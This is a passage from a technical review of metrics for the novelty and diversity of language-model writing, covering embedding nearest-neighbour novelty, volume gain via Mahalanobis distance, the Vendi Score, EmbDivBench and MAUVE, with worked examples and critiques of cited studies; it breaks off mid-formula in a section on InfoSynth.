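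Lu, Liu and colleagues also tried matching sequences by their embeddings, and found little difference in L-uniqueness between human plots (0.90) and model plots (0.88) at a length of 5. This is weak evidence against near-verbatim matching, because the embedding version must have missed matches that exact search finds, unless the 30 human plots in this smaller test were extremely unusual. Accepting near matches as well as exact ones can only lower a text's L-uniqueness, yet the human score is almost twice the 0.48 that exact matching gave with the same corpus.

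### The closest passage in meaning

Li and colleagues search for meaning instead of wording. They embed both the 250-word chunks of their novels and the generated text with *all-mpnet-base-v2*. A program then computes the cosine similarity between the generated text's embedding u and the embedding v of every chunk, keeps the highest value and subtracts it from 1:

novelty(u) = 1 − max cos(u, v)

If a corpus had three chunks with similarities of 0.31, 0.48 and 0.62 to the generated text, the nearest-neighbour overlap would be 0.62 and the novelty 0.38. Changing the first two chunks would not affect either score as long as their similarities stayed at or below 0.62.

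Enlarging the corpus can only lower this score or leave it unchanged. The old chunks are still there, so the maximum similarity is at least as high as before. In the example, adding a chunk with a similarity of 0.55 changes nothing, while adding one with a similarity of 0.70 lowers the novelty to 0.30. The same holds for n-gram novelty and L-uniqueness, since new documents can only add matches. KL divergence, however, can rise or fall when the corpus grows.

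The same story could score 0.44 against a thousand novels and 0.35 against ten thousand. The score also has no natural zero point for originality. Li and colleagues report averages of 0.345 for a single agent and 0.441 for LLM Review, which are comparable because the corpus is the same, but they don't show whether 0.441 is high for a science fiction story. That would require a human baseline, preferably from authors who have no other books in the corpus, because two novels from one series are likely to match each other unusually well.

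### A sentence against a 250-word chunk

Li and colleagues describe u as the embedding of a generated sentence, while v is the embedding of a chunk of about 250 words. This difference in length is a problem because a chunk's embedding has to represent the whole chunk, and one sentence is a small part of it.

A simplified calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a chunk contains m sentences, its embedding is the average of their embeddings, each of length 1, and any two of the sentences have a cosine similarity of c. The similarity between one of these sentences and the whole chunk is then

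√[(1 + (m − 1)c) / m]

With 16 sentences and c = 0.2, this is exactly 0.5. A sentence copied word for word from the novel would get a novelty score of 0.5, which is higher than the LLM Review average. With c = 0.4, it would get 0.34, about the same as the single agent's average. A real encoder reads the chunk as a whole and doesn't average its sentences, so the exact figures would differ, but a copied sentence would still fall well short of a perfect match.

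The bias also varies from sentence to sentence. A sentence that sums up a scene probably lies closer to the scene's embedding than "She nodded" does, even though "She nodded" is far less original. A method that produced more short lines of dialogue might therefore seem more novel.

Embedding the whole 300-word story at once would make the two lengths nearly equal, but the story would slightly exceed the encoder's default limit of 384 word pieces. Li and colleagues mention a limit of 512, which would be enough if they had changed the default. The safest remedy is to cut the stories and novels into pieces of equal length that fit the limit, with neighbouring pieces overlapping so that a scene isn't split in two.

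### One match out of hundreds of thousands

A thousand novels make about 320,000 chunks of 250 words, but the score depends only on the chunk closest to the story. If that chunk shares an unusual subject with the story, such as mining ice on Saturn's rings, the story looks derivative even though nothing else in the corpus resembles it. A second story might describe an alien invasion that resembles thousands of chunks, but none as closely. The second story would get the higher novelty score, although most readers would call it less original.

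Counting the documents that a text draws on helps separate these cases. Lu, Sclar and colleagues measured how many web documents it takes to match at least half the words in a passage, counting near-verbatim matches of five or more words. Passages by language models took 13 documents on average and human passages took 41, so the models' wording was concentrated in fewer sources.

Averaging over several neighbours is another option. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) does this for the step from one sentence to the next, defined as the second sentence's embedding minus the first's. It compares each step with those that follow similar sentences in the corpus, using up to ten such neighbours in its tests on US federal regulations. The score is the distance from the neighbours' average step, measured in standard deviations, so the same distance counts for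 less where steps in the corpus vary widely.

On questions about the regulations, the average score was 1.23 for a model's correct answers and 1.58 for answers that contradicted the rules. The method was also applied to about 57,000 English books from Project Gutenberg as a test of novelty. However, a text made entirely of familiar scenes in an unfamiliar order could score high, so the score does not measure how close a text is to its nearest match.

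### A retrieval test with a human baseline

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, address the problem of unequal lengths and add a human baseline. They define novelty as Li and colleagues do, as the smallest cosine distance to any document in the corpus, but their corpus is the model's entire pretraining data. This requires models with public training data, so they chose SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models, at 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. For each size they tested a pretrained-only and an instruction-tuned version.

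They cut the training text into chunks of 512 tokens, with an overlap of 50 tokens between neighbours. The embeddings and search indices take up about 20 terabytes, and the project used roughly 8,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. The test itself has three stages:

1. An encoder called GIST embeds the generated text, and a search program retrieves the 100 chunks with the most similar embeddings. This stage is fast but coarse.
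2. The program cuts the generated text and the retrieved chunks into pieces of equal length, from 50 to 500 tokens. A slower model, ColBERTv2, compares each generated piece with the retrieved ones, and the program keeps the highest score. ColBERTv2 has an embedding for every token and looks for the best partner of each, so it is less likely than a single embedding to lose a detail.
3. Human writing from outside the training text goes through the first two stages as well. The program divides each generated piece's score by the median human score for the same kind of text and the same length.

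If the median human piece scored 20 and a generated piece scored 24, the calibrated similarity would be 1.2. A value of 1 means the generated text is as close to the training data as comparable human writing is. Higher values mean less novelty, which is the reverse of most of the scores so far.

The baseline is necessary because even human text that is certainly not in the training data gets a positive similarity, which varies with length and subject. Davydov and colleagues attribute this to the redundancy of language and to biases in the search. In a separate check on 9,518 documents, for example, their search ranked a chunk slightly lower when the relevant sentence came near its end. They also checked whether 100 candidates were enough. The best match usually came from the first 20 and hardly ever from the last ten, so a longer list would have changed little.

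The division also has limits. When Davydov and colleagues replaced the reference answers to one set of questions with other approved answers, the values changed and two of the instruction-tuned models swapped places in the ranking. Dividing both models' scores by the same number could not have reversed their order, so each model probably had its own baseline, drawn from the questions it had answered correctly. If so, a difference between two models can come partly from their baselines.

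### Findings on SmolLM and SmolLM2

To study open-ended writing, Davydov and colleagues took 1,210 long documents from the Reddit and scientific-paper sections of Dolma, which was not part of the models' training data. In one condition, the models continued a document from its first 1,000 tokens. In the other, they wrote with no prompt or with only a neutral instruction such as "Generate a text".

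The continuations were more novel than the unprompted texts. Their calibrated similarity was about 1, the human level, for SmolLM and slightly higher for SmolLM2. A model that continues an unfamiliar document stays on its subject, so some of this novelty comes from the person who wrote the opening. The unprompted texts could be about anything, but they were compared with the same baseline of Reddit posts and scientific papers. SmolLM and SmolLM2 were trained largely on educational web pages and similar material, so part of the difference may come from subject matter rather than how much the models reuse.

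Unprompted texts also became more novel as the pieces grew longer, except for the instruction-tuned SmolLM2 models at 450 and 500 tokens. This fits the RAVEN result that models reuse small structures more than large ones. Davydov and colleagues describe this pattern as novelty increasing with the length of the output, but they varied the length of the pieces being compared. A model could produce the same pattern without becoming more original towards the end of a text. Comparing the first 500 tokens of each output with the last 500 would test directly whether models become more original later in a text.

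Nonsense is also far from anything in the training data, so the researchers read 50 unprompted texts from each SmolLM2 model and removed the incoherent ones, at most eight per model. The trends remained without them. The researchers also kept only acceptable answers in three further tasks: school mathematics, rewriting, and TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions. Correct mathematics solutions were closer to the training data than answers in the other two tasks, probably because there are few ways to write out a short calculation.

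Smaller SmolLM2 models were more novel than larger ones in most of these tests, which Davydov and colleagues link to greater memorisation in larger models. But the two instruction-tuned models hardly differed in rewriting, and the older SmolLM family showed no consistent pattern. In unprompted writing, the smaller pretrained-only SmolLM2 model was closer to its training text than the larger one. The abstract of the ICML 2026 workshop version of *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* lists three key findings, on long-range reuse, differences between tasks, and the effect of instruction tuning, but none on model size.

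Instruction tuning made SmolLM2's output more novel in all three tasks. It clearly did the same for SmolLM only on TruthfulQA, and in rewriting, the larger SmolLM model's output was more novel before tuning at most of the shorter lengths. Each model's score covers only what it got right, so the comparison also involves different questions. For example, the larger SmolLM2 model solved 394 mathematics problems before instruction tuning and 649 after.

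These scores are hard to interpret, as an example from TruthfulQA shows. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, the larger pretrained-only SmolLM2 model answered that it is not harmful, and its calibrated similarity was 4.88. The instruction-tuned version warned of a blockage in the digestive system and scored 0.51. The evaluation counted both answers as correct, although the reference answer is that the gum passes through. The instruction-tuned model's answer may be more novel partly because it is less accurate.

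In another example, someone asks the model how many people are in its family. The instruction-tuned model replies that, as an AI, it has no personal experiences, and this reply has a similarity of 0.52 to its nearest match in the corpus. The reply is a common chatbot response, but it counts as novel here because the model learned it during instruction tuning and the corpus contains only the pretraining text. Davydov and colleagues acknowledge this effect but don't measure how much of the overall increase it explains. Adding the instruction-tuning data to the corpus would show how much.

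Lu, Sclar and colleagues found the opposite effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model further by rewarding the answers people prefer, lowered the Creativity Index by 30% on average, but by only 9% when near-verbatim matches also counted. This suggests that the training mostly made the models' phrasing more conventional. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since they concern different models, tasks and corpora, and a model can use stock phrases to say something its pretraining text doesn't contain.

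### A paraphrase and a stock phrase

Searching for wording and searching for meaning fail on different texts. Suppose the corpus contains "The captain ordered the crew to abandon the burning ship", and a model writes "On the commander's instructions, all hands left the blazing vessel". The two sentences share no two consecutive words. Unless its phrases occur elsewhere in the corpus, the model's sentence gets the highest possible n-gram novelty and L-uniqueness, although it describes the same event. An encoder would probably place the two sentences close together, so a semantic score would detect the reuse.

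Light editing can defeat an exact search. If someone replaces every fifth word of a copied page, no five-word sequence of the original survives. Near-verbatim matching catches such substitutions but may miss a paraphrase that rearranges the whole sentence.

Suppose a model writes "Once upon a time there was a tax on moonlight". The first seven of its ten words are a stock opening that any large corpus contains. If nothing else in the sentence matches, its L-uniqueness at a length of 5 is only 0.3. The idea is in the other three words, and a semantic search would find little that resembles it unless the corpus has a story about taxing moonlight. But if the encoder gives a lot of weight to the opening, the search might return an ordinary fairy tale.

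Computing both scores is therefore more useful than choosing one, because differences between them help identify the kind of reuse. A close match in meaning suggests paraphrase if the wording is new. Familiar wording without such a match suggests stock phrases in a new setting. The matched passages should be reported with the scores, since a reader can often tell quickly whether a story has borrowed a whole plot or only a detail, such as a spaceship.

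## What does embedding volume measure?

Embedding volume gain measures how far a story's passages lie from the centre of the corpus, relative to how far the corpus's own passages lie from it. It depends on the shape of the whole cloud of passages, unlike a nearest-match score, which depends on a single passage. A story can get a high score by repeating itself, so the formula doesn't support Li and colleagues' description of volume gain as a measure of "how broadly a generated story spreads in the embedding space".

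### Covariance and the ellipsoid

Imagine an encoder that describes a passage with only two numbers, one for the amount of machinery in it and one for the amount of fighting. The 768 numbers of a real embedding have no such tidy meanings, but the arithmetic is the same. The variance of each number is its average squared deviation from the corpus mean. The covariance of the two numbers is the average product of their deviations, so it is positive if passages with a lot of machinery also tend to have a lot of fighting. A covariance matrix, written Σ, has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. For two numbers, its determinant is

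det Σ = (variance of machinery) × (variance of fighting) − (covariance)²

If the variances are 4 and 1 and the covariance is zero, the determinant is 4. The corresponding ellipse is centered on the corpus mean and extends one standard deviation along each axis, 2 units for machinery and 1 for fighting. Its area is π√4, or about 6.3. If the covariance is 1.6, the determinant falls to 1.44 and the area to about 3.8. Each number varies as much as before, but the two now mostly vary together, so the passages fill a narrow diagonal band.

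With 768 numbers, the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid, and the determinant is proportional to the square of its volume. Volume gain is the change in the determinant's logarithm when the story joins the corpus:

gain = log det Σ(corpus and story) − log det Σ(corpus)

Li and colleagues add a small constant, ε, to every variance before taking the determinant. Without it, the determinant would be zero if the corpus didn't vary at all in some direction, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Their average gain of 0.0211 for LLM Review means the ellipsoid's volume grows by about 1.1%, compared with 0.7% for the single agent.

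### The gain from one passage

A corpus has N passages with mean μ and covariance Σ, and a story adds one passage, x. Leaving ε aside, the new covariance is

Σ(new) = [N/(N+1)] × [Σ + (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ/(N+1)]

The new passage has two effects. The factor N/(N+1) shrinks the ellipsoid slightly in every direction, because the old passages now have a smaller share in the average. The added term, built from the products of the new passage's deviations, stretches the ellipsoid towards x. Taking the determinant applies the shrinkage once for each of the d dimensions and turns the stretch into a single factor, which gives

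gain = d log(N/(N+1)) + log(1 + D²/(N+1))

The first term is the same for every passage. The passage itself matters only through D, its Mahalanobis distance from the corpus mean:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

When the numbers are uncorrelated, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of each number's squared deviation divided by its variance. The distance is therefore measured in standard deviations. The table below uses the two-number encoder with variances of 4 and 1, no covariance, and a corpus of 99 passages.

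| New passage, relative to the mean | Ordinary distance | D² | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly average | 0 | 0 | −0.020 |
| Machinery +2, fighting +1 | 2.2 | 2 | −0.0003 |
| Machinery +4, fighting average | 4 | 4 | 0.019 |
| Machinery average, fighting +4 | 4 | 16 | 0.128 |

For the last passage, D² is 0²/4 + 4²/1 = 16, so the gain is 2 log(99/100) + log(1.16) = −0.020 + 0.148 = 0.128. The passage with extra machinery is equally far from the mean by ordinary distance, but its gain is about a seventh as large because passages in this corpus differ more in machinery than in fighting.

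Unusual combinations of values also raise D². In the narrow diagonal band, where the covariance is 1.6, a passage with machinery at +2 and fighting at +1 has a D² of only 1.1, while one with machinery at +2 and fighting at −1 has a D² of 10. Neither value in the second passage is extreme on its own, but the corpus has hardly any passages with a lot of machinery and little fighting.

### Corpus size and story length

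For a large corpus and a story of m chunks, the gain is approximately

gain ≈ [(D₁² − d) + (D₂² − d) + … + (Dₘ² − d)] / N

The average of D² over the corpus's own passages is exactly d, so the bracket (D² − d) measures how much more atypical a passage is than the average corpus passage. This gives volume gain a natural zero point, which KL divergence and nearest-neighbour distance lack. The zero point doesn't replace a human baseline, because a new novel by an author outside the corpus could well score above zero too.

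The gain is negative when a story's passages are more typical than the corpus average. That is awkward for a measure of coverage, because adding a story can't make a collection cover less ground. The ellipsoid shrinks because it summarises average spread, which a passage near the centre lowers. All the average gains that Li and colleagues report are positive, the lowest being 0.0068 for GPT-4o.

Because N is in the denominator, doubling the corpus with more novels of the same kind halves the gain, even though the story is just as unusual. Readers can't compare gains from papers that use different corpora without adjusting for size. Multiplying the gain by N and dividing by m gives the average excess per chunk, which is easier to interpret.

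For the single agent, the reported gain of 0.0138 and a corpus of about 320,000 chunks imply a total excess of about 4,400. If each story supplied two chunks, their average D² would be nearly 3,000, almost four times the corpus average of 768. If the program embedded about 20 sentences separately, the average would be around 990, or 1.3 times the corpus average. The published gain is compatible with both averages, even though they imply very different degrees of strangeness in the stories. Reporting N and m would show which average is correct.

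The sum also grows with the number of atypical chunks, so longer stories tend to score higher. Chunk boundaries make this worse for stories of about 300 words. If a program splits stories the way it splits the novels, a 245-word story becomes one chunk, while a 300-word story becomes a 250-word chunk and a 50-word chunk. The 50-word chunk may be atypical just because it is short, since nearly every chunk in the corpus is about five times as long.

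LLM Review's volume gain is about 1.5 times the single agent's. Stories with 50% more chunks could produce that difference without being more unusual, but the extra length would also lower their KL divergence, and LLM Review's KL divergence rose. Length alone therefore can't explain both results, though it could explain part of the volume gain.

### Directions in which the corpus hardly varies

Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to the directions in which the corpus varies least. Science fiction novels differ a great deal in setting, so a story in an odd setting may gain little. They probably differ much less in features such as spelling conventions, punctuation, and the use of headings and bullet points. If the encoder represents any of these features, a story that is unusual in that feature could gain a lot without containing a new idea.

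This weighting also partly undoes the encoder's training, which used cosine similarity and so counted every direction at its original scale. Dividing by the variance rescales the directions so that the corpus varies equally in all of them, including directions that may be mostly noise.

The constant ε limits the effect, so its value matters. If the embeddings have length 1, their variances add up to at most 1, so the average variance over 768 dimensions is at most 0.0013. In a direction with a variance of 0.0001, an ε of 0.000001 reduces the weight by 1%, while an ε of 0.001 divides it by 11. Li and colleagues don't give the value they used.

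### Ten copies of one passage

The approximate formula adds up each chunk's distance from the centre of the corpus but does not include the distances between chunks. It therefore gives ten copies of one unusual passage about the same score as ten passages that are equally unusual in unrelated ways.

Computing the determinants exactly confirms this. With 320,000 corpus chunks, 768 dimensions and a D² of 1,536 for every new passage, ten copies of one passage produce a gain of 0.0229. Ten passages that depart from the mean in uncorrelated directions produce a gain of 0.0239, which is 4% more. For two chunks, about the length of a 300-word story, the difference is 0.5%.

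A varied set of passages can score lower than a repetitive one. Ten passages on ten different but familiar subjects, each with a D² of 600, would have a gain of about −0.005. That is lower than the gain for one passage repeated ten times, though a reader would surely say the ten different passages range more widely. So "semantic spread" is a misleading name for volume gain. Li and colleagues are right to classify it as a measure of novelty, and "total atypicality" would be a clearer description.

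Novelty and spread are easy to measure separately. *A Geometric Profile of Semantic Information in Text* (Kompaneets, 2026) defines novelty as the logarithm of one plus the Mahalanobis distance between a text's average sentence and a neutral baseline. It bases breadth, its measure of spread, only on the differences among the text's own sentences. Emily Dickinson's poems and European Union legal texts have nearly the same novelty, 3.3 and 3.2, but their breadths are 0.3 and 2.3. The paper merges near-duplicate sentences before measuring breadth, so repeating a text three times leaves its breadth almost unchanged, whereas tripling a story roughly triples its volume gain.

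The method is weakened by its baseline of only 40 sentences, which is far too few to estimate variances in 768 dimensions. Kompaneets therefore blends the measured covariance with one that has equal variance in all directions, giving the latter a weight of about 0.66. This removes much of the special weighting of low-variance directions.

### Measures of spread within a set

Several other measures use only the distances among the texts in a set. For a set of two texts, three of these measures can be calculated by hand from the cosine similarity.

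| Similarity of the two texts | Mean pairwise distance | Determinant of similarity matrix | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Mean pairwise distance is still common in work on creative writing and ideas. *One Model, Many Modes* computes it over the responses to each prompt and measures novelty separately, as the distance to the closest response from the underlying model. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* supplements mean pairwise distance with the Vendi Score.

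Average distance can be as high for a few tight clusters as for an even spread, or higher. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) places 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. Putting four points on each corner gives an average distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while a more even arrangement gives 0.71. A model that wrote four copies each of four very different stories could therefore score higher than one that wrote 16 different stories.

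For embeddings of length 1, mean pairwise distance is almost exactly the sum of the variances along the axes of the covariance ellipsoid, while the determinant of the covariance is their product. Variances of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same sum as variances of 0.9 and 0.1, but their products are 0.25 and 0.09. The determinant is therefore smaller when most of the variation is in one direction, even if the sum is the same.

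Log-determinant diversity applies the same idea to the matrix of cosine similarities between all pairs of texts. The determinant is the squared volume of the box that the embeddings span. One exact duplicate flattens the box and makes the determinant zero, however varied the other texts are. A small ε again keeps the logarithm finite. Volume gain, by contrast, scores a copy almost like a new text, although it also uses a log-determinant.

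The determinant can also rise when two texts become more alike, although a measure of diversity should fall. In an example by Mironov and Prokhorenkova, three texts have pairwise similarities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. Raising the 0.2 to 0.3 increases the determinant from 0.278 to 0.312.

There is some evidence that log-determinants measure something useful. *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* (2024) reports a correlation of −0.85 between a dataset's log-determinant distance and how well models trained on it follow instructions. The distance is smaller for more diverse data, so models trained on more diverse datasets tended to follow instructions better. But datasets that differ in diversity usually differ in quality too, so the correlation doesn't show that diversity caused the improvement.

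### The Vendi Score

The Vendi Score estimates how many completely different texts would be as diverse as the set. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, divide the similarity matrix by the number of texts, n, and take the eigenvalues λ of the result, which are never negative and add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The Vendi Score of n texts is 1 if they are all identical and n if no two have anything in common. It is easier to interpret than an average distance. For example, a large set might consist of equal-sized groups of identical texts, with nothing in common between groups. Going from two groups to four and then eight raises the Vendi Score from 2 to 4 to 8. Mean pairwise distance goes from about 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875, so each doubling adds less to the distance.

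Researchers disagree about how a diversity measure should treat duplicates. Limbeck, Andreeva and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations*, argue that adding an exact copy should leave diversity unchanged. The Vendi Score of two unrelated texts is 2, but adding a copy of one lowers it to 1.89 because the set becomes less balanced. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *PLDiv*, propose a measure that exact copies don't change. It adds up the squared lengths of the links in the shortest network connecting all the texts.

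For samples from a language model, the Vendi Score's behaviour seems preferable. If a model writes one story 99 times and an unrelated story once, its output is monotonous, and the Vendi Score is 1.06. A measure that ignores duplicates gives this output the same score as one copy of each story.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score with a parameter q, which adjusts how much the rare story counts. The original score has q = 1. The 99-to-1 set scores 1.72 when q is 0.1 and 1.01 when q is infinite. The paper recommends values from 0.1 to 0.5 for measuring diversity, and infinity for detecting duplication or memorisation.

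The Vendi Score can also fall when points move further apart. In Mironov and Prokhorenkova's example of three points on a circle, moving one further from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. They require a diversity measure to rise whenever a distance between points rises, to penalise duplicates, and to change smoothly. None of the existing measures they examined meets all three conditions. They construct two that do, but both take too long to compute for practical use.

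Convex hull volume is the volume of the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every embedding. A new text increases the volume only if its embedding falls outside that region, so duplicates add nothing. The measure ignores how the texts are distributed inside the region, and a single outlier can account for most of the volume. In 768 dimensions, the volume is zero for any set of fewer than 769 texts, so in practice researchers first compress the embeddings to two or three dimensions, which can distort the distances between them.

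### EmbDivBench

Counterexamples show that a measure can fail but not how often it fails on real text. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures with a benchmark called EmbDivBench, which separates three components of diversity:

- Variety is the number of categories in a dataset. It rises from 10 to 50 in the tests.
- Balance is how evenly the texts are divided among 50 categories. It ranges from equal shares to a dataset where one category has half the texts and the next four have another 30%.
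- Disparity is how different the categories are from each other. The tests keep 50 categories but draw them from between 10 and 50 broader groups.

Each test uses five datasets of 10,000 items each, and the datasets differ in only one component. A measure scores 1 if it ranks the datasets correctly and −1 if it reverses the order, and the result is an average over five random versions. One set of tests uses simulated points in 384 dimensions. The other uses sentences from English Wikipedia, with article topics as the categories and subject domains as the broader groups.

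Log-determinant diversity ordered the simulated datasets perfectly by disparity, scoring 1.00, but scored only 0.24 on the Wikipedia sentences. The topic labels could explain some of the drop. One of the researchers checked 750 sentences and found that 17.9% were not about their assigned topic. Topics from different domains can also be close in meaning, such as "History of mathematics" and "Mathematician". But Graph Entropy scored 0.80 on the same disparity tests, so the labels can't explain the whole drop.

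The shape of real embeddings is probably another cause. Each simulated cluster spreads equally in all directions, while real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Doubling the variance in a nearly flat direction raises a log-determinant as much as doubling it in the widest one, so noise in the flat directions can hide a real difference. Volume gain gives extra weight to flat directions for the same reason, but it was not among the 21 measures, so the figure of 0.24 doesn't apply to it directly.

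Graph Entropy was the best measure overall, with an average of 0.88 on Wikipedia. It converts each text's distances to the other texts into shares of their total, takes the entropy of those shares, and adds up the entropies for all the texts. The Vendi Score averaged 0.77. Mean pairwise distance averaged about half as much on Wikipedia as on simulated data, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. Convex hull volume was the worst on both simulated and real data, although the test first compressed the embeddings to two dimensions, which may partly explain its poor results.

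No measure responded to one component alone, so a model could score higher by covering more subjects or just by dividing its stories more evenly among the same ones. The results may also not apply to small sets. Comparing five ideas at a time gives only ten distances, while EmbDivBench has about 50 million per dataset.

Graph Entropy is good at ranking but hard to interpret as an amount. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan et al., 2026), a paper on a software package with 22 such measures, compares 1,000 lines of news with equally large mixtures of news and up to three other sources. Graph Entropy rose from 6,898.4 to 6,902.2, where the maximum for 1,000 texts is about 6,907. The Vendi Score rose from 90 to 203, a change readers can understand without knowing the formula.

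### The choice of encoder

Changing the encoder can change which measure works. On EmbDivBench, mean pairwise distance was weak on both variety and balance with MiniLM, the small encoder used in the main tests. It was reasonable on both with the larger Qwen3 encoder, and strong on balance but weak on variety with E5, which is similar in size to Qwen3. Graph Entropy's disparity score fell from 0.80 with MiniLM to 0.50 with Qwen3. For disparity, Su and colleagues recommend the total length of the shortest network that connects all the texts, because it averaged 0.70 over the three encoders, compared with 0.61 for Graph Entropy.

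An encoder also has to represent the kind of difference that a researcher wants to measure. The *emb-diversity* package includes a comparison of about 800 essays by people with essays by language models on the same topics. With *all-mpnet-base-v2*, the encoder that Li and colleagues use, the mean pairwise distances were almost equal, at 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. With an encoder trained to recognise writing style, they were 0.348 and 0.089. The models' essays were about as varied in content as the human ones but much more similar in style, and the distances from the first encoder barely reflected that similarity.

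The same could happen with stories. If LLM Review made the agents' plots more unusual but left all the agents writing in the same voice, scores from *all-mpnet-base-v2* would probably reflect only the change in plot. Computing volume gain again with a style encoder would show whether the prose had also moved away from the novels. The two gains are not directly comparable, because even the number of dimensions affects the scale. If every chunk's D² is 30% above the corpus average, the excess per chunk is about 230 with a 768-dimensional encoder and 115 with a 384-dimensional one. The gain is therefore half as large with the second encoder, although the story is equally atypical in both.

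## How is a whole collection of texts compared with human writing?

Comparing a collection of texts with human writing requires looking at its distribution, meaning which kinds of text it contains and how often each occurs. Averaging the scores of individual texts loses this information. If a model writes a hundred copies of one unusual story, their average novelty is as high as that of a single copy, but the collection has no diversity.

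Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, tested this on two common scores by replacing a growing share of a sample with copies of a single text. Token entropy, which measures how evenly each text spreads over its tokens, didn't change. Generative perplexity, which is based on the texts' average surprisal, fell, which researchers usually consider an improvement.

### MAUVE

MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, introduced, is a popular score for whole collections. It applies KL divergence to kinds of text instead of words. Applying it to complete texts wouldn't work, because almost every story is unique. Two collections would have no text in common, and the divergence would be infinite. The calculation therefore groups similar texts first:

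1. An encoder embeds every text in both collections. The original experiments used GPT-2 Large as the encoder and 5,000 generated texts per model.
2. A clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts all the embeddings together into clusters, 500 by default in the 2021 paper.
3. The program counts what share of each collection falls into each cluster. This gives two histograms, P for the human texts and Q for the generated ones. (For word frequencies above, p was the generated text.)
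4. It mixes the histograms in varying proportions, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q with λ between 0 and 1, and computes the KL divergence of each histogram from each mixture.
5. Every λ gives one point on a curve, with the coordinates exp(−c·KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−c·KL(P‖R)). The constant c is usually 5. MAUVE is the area under the curve.

The two divergences measure different kinds of error. KL(Q‖P) is large if the model often writes texts that people hardly ever write, such as the same phrase repeated over and over. KL(P‖Q) is large if people write kinds of text that the model hardly ever produces. Mixing the histograms keeps both divergences finite, as averaging does in Jensen-Shannon divergence.

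Suppose there are only two clusters, stories about first contact with aliens and stories about time travel. People write equal numbers of each, but 90% of the model's stories are about first contact. Three points on the curve follow.

| λ | First contact / time travel in the mixture | exp(−5·KL(Q‖R)) | exp(−5·KL(P‖R)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86% / 14% | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 70% / 30% | 0.56 | 0.65 |
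| 0.9 | 54% / 46% | 0.22 | 0.98 |

The area under the curve is about 0.67. Identical histograms would score 1. Swapping the two histograms mirrors the curve without changing its area, so the score would still be about 0.67 if people wrote 90% of their stories about first contact and the model divided its stories equally. MAUVE therefore can't distinguish a model that is narrower than human writers from one that is broader.

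In the 2021 experiments, GPT-2's largest version had a MAUVE score of 0.02 on web text when it always chose the most probable token, which produces very repetitive writing. It scored 0.88 when it sampled from all tokens and 0.94 with nucleus sampling, which leaves out the least probable ones. Pillutla and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare texts from eight combinations of model size and sampling method. MAUVE's rank correlation with the workers' preferences was 0.95 for how human the text seemed, 0.86 for how sensible it was and 0.81 for how interesting it was.

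Eight versions of one model are a small test. A longer paper, *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2023), allowed for random variation between runs and reported worst-case correlations of 0.86, 0.76 and 0.71. It also tested a much simpler encoder that averages the embeddings of a text's words and so ignores their order. This encoder's worst-case correlation for human-like text was 0.93, slightly better than GPT-2's. A score can evidently rank ordinary models well even if shuffling the words in each text would leave the score unchanged.

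*On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) attributes MAUVE's success largely to the clusters. Changes to syntax or coherence moved texts between clusters, while several kinds of surface change did not.

### Current use and criticism of MAUVE

MAUVE is still in use in 2026, often to check how closely a new type of language model reproduces its training text. Its scores depend heavily on the set-up. *ELF* (2026) reports a score of 0.831 for its model ELF-B, while *AURORA-LM* (2026) reports 0.768 for the same model, using fewer reference texts and a different length limit. Pillutla and colleagues recommend using MAUVE only to compare models under the same set-up, with at least 1,000 texts in each collection and at least 256 tokens in each text. The 100 stories per method in the *LLM Review* experiment would be far too few for this.

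Researchers disagree about how sample size affects the score. Pillutla and colleagues found that scores usually fall as the sample grows, so a small sample makes the model look better. *GEMCo* (2026), a paper on counselling conversations, states that scores rise. The number of clusters may explain the disagreement. If the number is fixed, a larger sample reduces chance differences between the histograms, which should raise the score. But researchers often use one cluster for every ten texts. A larger sample then also has narrower clusters, which reveal more differences and should lower the score. Kornhardt and colleagues found that with this setting the score had still not stabilized at 5,000 texts.

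The encoder causes other problems. MAUVE often represents a text by GPT-2's internal state at the last token, and Kornhardt and colleagues could replace words near the beginning with random ones without changing the score. Their own measure, SOL, which uses the states at all tokens, detected the change and agreed better with human rankings. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) points out that several encoders in published MAUVE evaluations discard everything after the first 75 to 256 tokens, and that weaker encoders can inflate the score. Text length also affects the score. When *GEMCo* divided real human messages into a shorter and a longer half, the MAUVE score between the halves was only 0.06.

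### Novelty and diversity in InfoSynth

Clusters aren't the only way to compute a divergence over meanings. Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSynth*, estimate it from distances between embeddings. They generate Python programming problems for testing language models, and they want problems that differ from existing ones and from each other. Their novelty score is KL(Q‖P), where Q is the distribution of the new problems and P that of an existing set. This direction gives a high score to problems of a kind that is common in the new set and rare in the old one. The estimate is

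novelty = (d/m) Σ log(νᵢ/ρᵢ) + log(n/(m − 1))

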